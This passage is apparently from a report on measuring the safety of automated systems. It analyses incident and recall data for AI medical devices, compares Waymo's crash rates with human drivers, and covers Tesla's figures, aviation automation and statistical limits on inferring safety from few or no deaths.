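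The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, encountered these problems when it used the data to compare Level 4 cars with human drivers. IIHS (2026) excluded 25 per cent of the unique records it investigated because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. It then set aside 78 per cent of the remaining crashes as less severe than those people typically report to the police, which left about one record in six.

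*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) describes 1,493 unique crashes involving automated driving systems between July 2021 and June 2025. Crashes of cars and other light vehicles rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, and the share with no safety driver on board rose from 14 to 84 per cent. Espeland, who works at NHTSA, notes that driverless crashes became more common as mileage grew and makes no claim about safety. The 1,493 crashes include many that the automated vehicle probably did not cause. The other vehicle struck the automated one in 94 per cent of the 303 sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way.

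IIHS asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage figures from every company. NHTSA declined to change the order, which it describes as an early-warning mechanism for defects and not a means of comparing technologies. It can still ask for mileage when it investigates. This is reasonable for a regulator looking for defects, because a dozen similar crashes deserve attention whatever the mileage. But researchers who want crash rates have to find the mileage elsewhere.

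### AI medical devices in MAUDE

The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to estimate how often a device causes harm, track changes over time, or compare devices. Many events go unreported, the causes of many reported events are unverified, and the database does not show how often devices are used. These gaps made it hard to interpret the increase in reports about the TruDi sinus-surgery system after AI was added to it. Even counting events is difficult, because a single summary report can cover many of them.

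*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines MAUDE reports on devices that use AI. The FDA had authorised about 950 such devices by August 2024. The study's final dataset has 823 devices, all cleared through the route that requires similarity to an existing product, and links them to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Of those reports, 857 concerned malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths.

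Both deaths involved users of the same blood glucose monitor, and neither person who reported a death attributed it to the device. One woman called the company about her husband's death, and a later clarification established that the device had played no part. In the other case, the user's husband said that she had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the monitor was involved. Under the FDA's rules, a report should count as a death only if the reporter believes that the device was or may have been a factor. The dataset therefore contains no death that anyone had clearly linked to an AI device, but this does not show that no such death occurred.

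Two products, the glucose monitor and a machine that identifies microbes, account for 594 of the 943 reports. They may be unusually faulty or popular, or their makers may be unusually careful about reporting. Some of the glucose monitor's reported malfunctions were users' mistakes, such as inserting expired test strips. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people, a fault that could easily kill someone.

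Many reports also lack details an investigator would need. None of the 943 shows where the event happened. The date is missing from 32 per cent, compared with 22 per cent of reports on all devices, and 73 per cent do not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 per cent for all devices. Some manufacturers tried to follow up and got no answer.

Another team linked 691 AI devices to MAUDE and found 489 reports: 458 of malfunctions, 30 of injuries and one of a death. Only 36 of the devices had any reports. The total number of reports is about half what Babic and colleagues found in the same database, so the count depends heavily on which devices researchers include and how they match them to reports.

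Babic and colleagues describe a further problem that better forms would not solve. Suppose software gives each of 100 patients an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. The software has greatly overestimated how many patients are ill, but a doctor who sees one healthy patient has no reason to report a malfunction, because an 80 per cent chance means that some patients will be healthy. If unnecessary treatment later killed some of the 70 healthy patients, each doctor might see only an isolated misfortune. Finding the error requires comparing predictions with outcomes across many patients.

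### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls are a somewhat firmer measure than individual reports, because a company or regulator has accepted that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 devices to the FDA's recall records and found that 60 of them (6.3 per cent) had been affected by a total of 182 recall events. The study counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as an event, so one fault could produce several. Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function to 44. About 43 per cent of the events came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the usual route.

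Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of devices from other companies (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press public companies to launch products early. But public companies may also sell more units and so have more chances to discover a fault, and the analysis did not adjust for sales or use. The analysis also left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, although an update is the obvious way to correct a software fault.

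Newer devices have had less time to be recalled. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this by modelling the time from authorisation to recall. Of 903 devices authorised by August 2024, 43 had been recalled. The share recalled was 2.6 per cent for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8 per cent for those without one and 7.2 per cent where this information was missing.

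The contrast shrank once the model took other features into account. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, it estimated a 3.7 per cent chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9 per cent without one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Where information about studies was missing, the hazard ratio was 1.39, meaning that the rate of recall at any given time was 39 per cent higher than with a study. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. Ren and colleagues still count this as a higher risk because they required only an 80 per cent probability that the ratio was above one. This result only weakly supports the plausible claim that missing clinical evidence leads to recalls.

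The clearest difference was that products combining software with hardware had 4.45 times the recall hazard (1.92 to 10.66) of software sold alone, so some recalls of "AI devices" may have little to do with AI. The model also used European safety notices as a predictor of recalls. Manufacturers issue those notices when they correct a device, so part of the association is probably circular.

Both studies measured recalls, not deaths. A manufacturer that never looks for faults may have no recalls, while a careful one may recall a product before it hurts anyone. The list of devices has since grown to 1,357, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, and the newest have had little time to accumulate reports or recalls.

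### Bounds on the true number of deaths

An analyst who does not know how many deaths go unreported can still work out limits. The economist Charles Manski developed a general approach to such problems, in which one makes only the assumptions one can defend and then gives the whole range of answers they allow. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose his bounds as one way to test risk models against incident databases. For unreported deaths, the calculation is short:

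True deaths = recorded deaths ÷ share of deaths reported

Suppose a database contains 10 separate deaths to which a device contributed, and people report between 20 and 80 per cent of such deaths. The true number is then between 12.5 and 50. To calculate a death rate, the analyst also needs to know how often people used the device.

| Share of deaths reported | True deaths | Deaths per million uses, if there were 1 million uses | Deaths per million uses, if there were 10 million uses |
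|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 12.5 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| 20 per cent | 50 | 50 | 5 |

If use was between 1 million and 10 million, the rate could be anywhere from 1.25 to 50 deaths per million uses, a fortyfold range. If nobody has any idea how much people used the device, the analyst can't calculate a rate. The recorded deaths may also include coincidences, as both deaths in the glucose monitor's record apparently were. If the analyst knows only that the device contributed to between five and 10 of the 10 recorded deaths, the lower limit for true deaths falls to 6.25.

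Trends are even less certain. If recorded deaths doubled the next year, from 10 to 20, and the share reported could again be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, true deaths could have halved, from 50 to 25, or risen eightfold, from 12.5 to 100. A new reporting rule or publicity could easily change the share, so an increase in reports after a recall notice is poor evidence that a device has become more dangerous.

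The range for the share of deaths that are reported has to come from outside the database. The old estimate that the FDA heard of less than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals is a poor guide to deaths today. It would imply more than 1,000 deaths for every 10 recorded, but it predates hospitals' duty to report, and people are probably more likely to report a death than a broken machine.

Comparing two independent databases can also help estimate the total number of deaths. If one lists 30 deaths, another lists 20, and 12 appear in both, then the first includes 12 of the second's 20, or 60 per cent. If it includes the same share of all deaths, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. The method works only if appearing in one database does not make a death more likely to appear in the other. Databases that rely on the same news stories do not meet this condition, so they overlap too much and the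 estimate is too low.

Even a good estimate of total deaths would not show which kinds are missing from the databases. Databases, like case reports, probably over-represent obvious failures, so an engineer who scaled up the recorded cases to match the total would put too much effort into preventing the kinds of death that people already notice.

### Near misses in aviation

Aviation collects evidence about failures that killed no one. In the United States, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report safety problems confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections give people a reason to report their own mistakes, including ones that no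 one else saw.

A crash in December 1974 showed why such a system was needed. The crew of TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

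MAUDE includes some near misses, because manufacturers must report certain malfunctions that hurt nobody, though they may fear that a report will lead to a lawsuit or a recall. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies generally have to report an incident only if it involved a physical impact. NHTSA rejected a suggestion that they also report near misses and successful automatic interventions, saying this would increase their workload. Near-miss reports would be especially useful for supervised cars, because drivers may often correct mistakes that would otherwise have caused a crash. A driverless taxi has no driver to describe a near miss, so the company would have to search its logs for events such as sudden braking close to a pedestrian.

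People can leave out what matters most even when reports are confidential. The captain who flew the plane the night before the Lion Air crash left the stick shaker out of his report. NASA also cautions that the number of voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is. Many airlines therefore also analyse recorder data from routine flights, which lets them count both hazardous events and flights on which nothing went wrong.

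## Death and injury rates per mile and per flight

Airlines have long counted their flights, but among the companies running driverless cars in the United States, only Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. Waymo and an insurers' research institute both estimate that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The size of the difference depends on how each made the comparison, and there have been too few fatal crashes to say much about death rates.

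### How to build a fair comparison

Comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers requires the number of crashes and miles driven for each group. Most of the work goes into counting crashes and miles the same way for both.

Comparisons of crash rates between robotaxis and human drivers should count the same outcomes, because robotaxi companies report contacts that hardly any driver would mention to the police. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Comparing all of Waymo's reported collisions with police-reported crashes would make its cars look dangerous. Crashes that injure somebody or set off an airbag are easier to identify for both robotaxis and human drivers.

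A fair comparison also has to cover similar roads and places. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a single national average would be a poor benchmark for either city. The company bases its human benchmark on police records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

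Robotaxi crash rates should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes per mile, rather than the number of crashes per mile, because one crash can involve several vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that collides with another car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, yet it looks twice as bad when compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

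Counting injured people per mile has a different drawback, because the rate falls as a fleet grows even if every car crashes as often as before. Cars in a larger fleet collide with one another more often, and each person injured in such a collision is counted only once, although two of the fleet's cars crashed.

Federal researchers estimate that about 32 per cent of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Waymo puts its reduction in injury crashes at 82 per cent, which would be about 74 per cent without this correction. The 32 per cent estimate is national and may not hold in each city. Waymo does not make a similar correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably favour human drivers slightly.

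### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's figures run through June 2026, by which time its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo vehicles in crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent |
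| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95 per cent |

Waymo produced these results about its own product, but it publishes the data needed to repeat the calculation and takes its crash data from reports that federal rules require it to file. A journal has also peer-reviewed the method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash for which Waymo's rate was significantly higher than that of human drivers.

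Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies by crash type. At human rates, its cars would have been in about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, 48 per cent fewer than the 169 expected at human rates, and this type accounts for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The software can keep the car from running a red light, but it has much less influence over whether a driver looking at a phone hits the car from behind. Secondary crashes, in which an earlier collision leads to another, were 59 per cent below the human rate. Among crashes in which an airbag deployed, the differences for head-on and secondary collisions were too small to rule out chance.

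Waymo announced in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. It estimated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, and assumed at least one injured person in each. That assumption is cautious, but the crash estimate is not a minimum. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes by human drivers, it would be about 510.

### The insurers' study

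The main outside check is *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They used this method instead of correcting for unreported human crashes. At least two of the three had to agree, and they kept the cases they marked "maybe". They kept 159 of the 736 crashes across all companies, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars driving without a human.

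Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, and people drove 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

Sorting crashes by their written descriptions is subjective, and the researchers did it only for the robotaxis, but the result could hold even if they misjudged many crashes. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 police-reportable crashes. For its true count to be that high, the researchers would have had to reject 139 reportable crashes by mistake, which is 45 per cent of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they rejected.

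The two sets of results differ much more by city than they do overall.

| Area | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021 to 2024 | Waymo: crashes with any injury, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76 per cent lower | 71 per cent lower |
| San Francisco | 35 per cent lower | 90 per cent lower |
| Los Angeles | 71 per cent lower | 65 per cent lower |
| Austin | 3 per cent higher | 84 per cent lower |
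| All areas studied | 68 per cent lower | 82 per cent lower |

The Austin figure in the IIHS column is based on only two crashes in about half a million miles, too few to mean much. The San Francisco figures are more informative. Part of the gap between them arises because the IIHS column covers all police-reportable crashes, while Waymo's covers only those with injuries. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figures give a reduction of about 76 per cent. Most of the remaining gap comes from the human benchmark, which is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is presumably due to geography, since the IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's benchmark is matched to the dense city streets where its cars drive. Waymo's benchmark is therefore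 closer to the driving its cars do, but it depends on more modelling.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls the IIHS study independent. Its funding and analysis were, but the mileage data came from Waymo, and two of the three researchers had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. The institute's president, quoted in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), said that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

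### Fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo

By late August 2026 there had been three, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). The Waymo was empty each time.

The first happened in San Francisco in January 2025. A speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, one of them a Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, found from federal records that this was the first fatal U.S. crash involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

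On 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning right and, according to the company, yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist, and its driver fled. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that the second vehicle ran over and killed the rider and that police were looking for its driver.

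Late on 7 August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo travelling in the opposite direction, according to the police account in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. He died in hospital. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) gives more detail, much of it from Waymo. The Waymo was going about 24 mph when it detected the man some 150 feet ahead, and it began to slow in case he crossed into its lane. It had slowed to about 5 mph when the SUV threw him roughly 30 feet into the Waymo's left rear side. The Waymo then stopped and stayed where it was, unlike the Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. Police held nobody at fault. It is not publicly known whether the second impact made the man's injuries worse.

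No later fatal crash appears to be on record. The most serious crash since then was probably in Phoenix on 16 November 2026, when a fast-moving vehicle hit one of two Waymos stopped at an intersection. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026) lists three people taken to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. That person was reportedly the driver of the vehicle that hit the Waymo.

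Waymo's cars have been involved in three fatal crashes, and nothing published so far suggests that their behaviour caused any of them. A comparison with people must still count such crashes, because the human figures also include blameless drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have had about six in 271.3 million miles. Waymo had two over that distance, excluding the Dallas crash, which came after June. The difference is encouraging but very imprecise, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths. The human figure also includes much driving on faster roads, where crashes are more often fatal.

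The fatal crashes also provide a check on Waymo's count of serious crashes. Its published reduction implies about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. But Teoh and colleagues list two driverless Waymo crashes with injuries coded as serious by the end of 2024, and the later deaths in San Francisco and Tempe bring the total to at least four. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, so police may have rated one of the injuries as milder, or the report may not have arrived. The discrepancy does not change the conclusion, because even six such crashes would still mean a reduction of about 90 per cent.

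### Who caused the injury crashes

Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* looked at all 45 Waymo crashes over six months of 2025 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 24, another vehicle hit a Waymo that was standing still, and in seven, another vehicle rear-ended a moving one. Of the 41 crashes that involved a driving mistake by a person or the software, 37 seemed mostly or entirely the fault of other drivers.

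Four of the cases involved no driving mistake. In three, a passenger leaving the Waymo opened a door into the path of a bicycle or scooter, so the injuries came from an interaction between the car, its passenger and a passing rider. In the fourth, a front wheel came off in Austin, which was an ordinary component fault. A safety assessment limited to the driving software would miss all four.

Waymo wrote the reports behind this tally, and fault can be hard to judge from one side's account. In Denver in August 2026, a driver pushed another car into a stopped Waymo. Both human drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no reason, while Waymo said it was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the rear driver for following too closely, which settles legal responsibility but not whether the Waymo needed to stop.

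Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were struck from behind 40 per cent less often than cars driven by humans. If Waymo's cars often braked without cause, other drivers should run into them unusually often. This evidence is weaker than the study's overall result, because it rests on 13 crashes and the interval around the estimate just includes no difference. Waymo's cars also ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but that figure is based on only two such crashes.

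### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chose where to drive, and the cities in its figures get little or no snow. Neither its data nor its benchmark covers snowy weather. Waymo replies that the people in the benchmark drive in the same places, and so under much the same conditions. This answers the objection that the comparison is unfair, but it gives no reason to expect the same result in a city with snowy winters, such as Minneapolis.

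Waymo has only limited mileage on freeways and excludes them from both its own figures and those for human drivers, as the IIHS did. Human drivers in the study areas had 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes on freeways, so the results don't cover a substantial part of ordinary driving.

Time of day could bias the comparison in either direction. Human crash rates are higher late at night, and 41 per cent of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, against 27 per cent of those involving human drivers. Waymo's cars may do more of their driving at night, or they may drive less safely in the dark. If they do drive more at night, adjusting the benchmark for time of day would make them compare even better with human drivers. The traffic data for human drivers are annual averages, so nobody can yet tell which explanation is right.

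Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, which have fewer people to hurt. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had no one on board when they crashed. Of those crashes, 19 per cent involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45 per cent for occupied Waymos. If the empty cars had carried people and had injuries at the higher rate, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 66 per cent, close to the figure for crashes of all kinds. Empty cars cannot account for the whole reduction, however. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes setting them off fell by 95 per cent.

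The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and the average is the right benchmark for that. Teoh and colleagues agree that the average is useful, but add that crashing less often than humans does not make a car "safe". A family choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, careful relative needs a different comparison, but no public data show how many miles sober, careful people drive. The nearest substitute is a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over about 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety equipment, so old cars explain little of its advantage.

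A lower crash rate per mile does not guarantee fewer crashes in total, because robotaxis can add traffic. A robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk does not reduce human driving, and robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. At 18 per cent of the human injury rate, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. Estimating the effect on a whole city would require knowing how riders would otherwise have travelled.

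The published rates also pool many versions of the software. Waymo notes that recent miles make up most of the total because its fleet has grown so fast. A faulty update could still do considerable harm before it noticeably changed an average over 271 million miles.

### Other robotaxis and Tesla

In the IIHS sample, Cruise's driverless cars had 41 police-reportable crashes and Waymo's had 64. Without Cruise's mileage, these counts do not show which company's cars crashed more often per mile.

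Tesla's Robotaxi service had driven about 3.3 million miles without a supervisor by October 2026. At the rates in Waymo's human benchmark, human drivers would have fewer than one crash with serious injury or death over that distance, so a record without deaths would not show whether the service is safer than they are. They would have about 12 injury crashes, which is enough for a first rough comparison if Tesla released its mileage by city and full descriptions of its crashes.

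Driver assistance is harder to assess because manufacturers may not hear of every crash, but Tesla publishes a crash rate. Its *Vehicle Safety Report* for the third quarter of 2025 gave one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per roughly 702,000 miles for US drivers in general, which suggests that Autopilot is about nine times as safe.

Tesla's comparison does not meet most of the standards that Waymo tries to meet in its own. Tesla counts mainly crashes that set off an airbag or a similar restraint, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes. Comparing airbag crashes in one group with all police-reported crashes in another would make two equally safe groups appear to differ more than fivefold. People also use Autopilot largely on highways, where all drivers have fewer crashes per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average American car.

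Even a perfectly matched figure would measure the software and the driver supervising it together. If drivers often take over just in time, the combined rate can be good even though the software would be dangerous alone. Tesla's figures are therefore a particularly poor guide to how its cars would perform without a driver.

Tesla also reports its results as miles between crashes, which makes changes look bigger than they are when crashes are already rare. Improving from 6 million to 7 million miles per crash prevents about 0.02 crashes per million miles, while improving from 500,000 to 600,000 prevents about 0.33, or 14 times as many.

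### Airliners

Airlines usually measure exposure in flights rather than miles, because most accidents happen around take-off and landing and a longer cruise adds little risk. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or 0.17 per million. It counted only one in 2023, so a single year is a poor guide to the trend.

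Airbus's regular report *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* sorts jets into four generations, largely by the automation on board. The long-run rates below are approximate.

| Generation | Typical equipment | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Dials and early autopilots | Boeing 707, Douglas DC-8 | About 3 |
| Second | More integrated autopilots | Boeing 727, early 737s | About 0.7 |
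| Third | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | Boeing 757, later 737s | About 0.2 |
| Fourth | Electronic controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | Airbus A320, Boeing 777 | About 0.1 |

The rate fell about thirtyfold, but automation does not account for all of the decline. Engines, weather radar, airports, air traffic control and crew training improved over the same decades. The largest drop, from about 3 to 0.7, came before the most capable automation existed.

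The later steps are better evidence, because airlines have flown third- and fourth-generation jets side by side for years. The kinds of accident that declined also match the equipment each generation added. The third generation brought better navigation displays and terrain warnings, and by Airbus's count, crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground were more than four-fifths less common than in the second. The fourth brought the limits on what a pilot can make the aircraft do, and loss-of-control accidents were at least three-quarters less common than in the third. Better training alone would probably not have produced that pattern.

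The result still calls for caution, partly because Airbus has an interest in it, since all its current jets belong to the fourth generation. Older aircraft also often end up with poorer airlines and under weaker oversight, which raises their accident rate whatever equipment they carry. And a terrain warning only alerts the pilots, who must then act, so its success is weak evidence about software that acts by itself. Automation probably explains a good part of the halving between the third and fourth generations, but that halving amounts to only about one fewer fatal accident per 10 million flights, out of a total fall of about 29.

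The average for a whole generation of aircraft can also hide a bad design. The 737 MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours when the Lion Air aircraft crashed. If its flights lasted about two hours, that was one fatal accident in 250,000 flights, or four per million, slightly worse than the average for the first jets. A rate based on one crash is very uncertain, but a second 737 MAX crashed less than five months later.

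## What can be inferred from few deaths or none

After its first crash, the 737 MAX fleet had a rate of about four fatal accidents per million flights, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.1 to well over 10. An aircraft as safe as the best modern jets could have had this record by chance, and so could one much less safe than the first jets. A record of no deaths, which most new systems still have, is just as easy to misread.

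### The zero-event limit

Statisticians usually start with the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is r events per mile and a fleet drives m miles, it should expect rm events, and

Chance of no event = e^(−rm)

where e is about 2.718. A fleet with a true rate of one death per 100 million miles has only a 5 per cent chance of driving 300 million miles without one.

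If no one dies in m miles, an analyst can still calculate an upper limit on the death rate r. When rm is 3 (more exactly, 2.996), the chance of no death is about 5 per cent. Any rate above 3/m would therefore have produced at least one death more than 95 per cent of the time, and 3/m is called the 95 per cent upper limit. The true rate may be just under the limit or far below it. The limit does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being lower, because that probability also depends on how plausible each rate was before the driving began.

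### What 275 million miles would show

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting the zero-event limit equal to that rate gives

m = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

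A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

If automated cars drive 275 million miles without a death, we can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a death rate above that of human drivers. People sometimes mistakenly cite this distance as enough to show that the cars are 20 per cent safer. Cars that were 20 per cent safer would average 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles, so they would have only a 9 per cent chance of finishing without one. To have an 80 per cent chance of driving that distance without a death, the cars would need to be about 13 times as safe as human drivers.

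To detect a modest improvement, researchers have to wait for deaths and count them.

| What the driving should show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths involving the automated cars | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than the human rate | None | 275 million |
| The death rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the human rate | About 96 | 8.8 billion |
| Cars that are 20 per cent safer are better than people, with a 50 per cent chance of detecting it | About 43 | 5 billion |
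| The same, with an 80 per cent chance | About 99 | 11 billion |
| Cars that are 5 per cent safer are better than people, with an 80 per cent chance | About 2,200 | 215 billion |

These distances are long because counts of deaths vary by chance. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the safer cars about 99. A count of that size often differs from its average by ten, so a gap of 25 is barely large enough to detect reliably.

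These figures are optimistic in that Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Showing a large improvement takes far fewer miles than showing a small one. By the same formula, cars that halved the death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles to show it. Injuries are also far more common than deaths, so showing a 20 per cent reduction in reported injuries would take 161 million miles. This is why Waymo can already report firm results for injuries but not for deaths.

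### Waymo's 271.3 million miles

No published evidence attributes a death to the driving of Waymo's cars over their 271.3 million miles. With no attributed deaths, the upper limit on the death rate is 2.996 ÷ 271.3 million, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, which is almost exactly the RAND benchmark. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week and presumably passed 275 million soon afterwards, but that would have lowered the limit only slightly.

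The cars had, however, been involved in two fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo calculates exact Poisson intervals for its own crash rates, and the same method works for two events. The upper limit is 7.22 expected events, at which the chance of seeing two or fewer is 2.5 per cent. The lower limit is 0.242 expected events, at which the chance of seeing two or more is 2.5 per cent. Dividing by the mileage gives a best estimate of 0.74 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles and an interval from 0.09 to 2.7, a thirtyfold range.

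Neither result is directly comparable with the national rate of 1.09. The limit of 1.10 leaves out deaths that other road users caused, which the national rate includes. The interval for involvements is based on the number of vehicles in fatal crashes rather than the number of people killed. The national rate also covers freeways, country roads, heavy trucks and motorcycles, whose riders died at about 20 times the overall rate, while Waymo's figures cover only city streets.

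At the human rate in the insurers' study, which is a closer match, Waymo's cars would have had about six fatal involvements. If six were their true average, they would have had two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. This is suggestive evidence that they are safer, but it falls just short of the usual 5 per cent standard. It is also fragile, because with three crashes over the same distance the figure would be 15 per cent. The fatal crash in Dallas did bring the total to three in August, although the cars had driven further by then.

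### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators want an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. By the zero-event rule, a test would need to run for three billion hours without a failure to support a claim of that reliability. Two papers published in 1993 argued that no practical test of software could support such a claim, and that the obvious shortcuts do not work either.

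Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the software is idle most of the time. If each input took a tenth of a second to process, a program that receives one input a day could process more than a million years' worth of inputs in 16 months. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs every second, so it has hardly any idle time to skip.

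Engineers can also fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent as programmers removed the first six bugs. Even if that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

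Redundancy can make a system more reliable, but how much depends on how often the redundant parts fail together. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong at once. If the versions fail independently, the system will fail much less often than any one version. But Knight and Leveson had 27 versions written for an experiment and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. A feasible test also can't rule out rare joint failures. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence implies a joint failure about once in 10 billion hours. The true rate might be a thousand times higher, once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably still reveal no joint failure.

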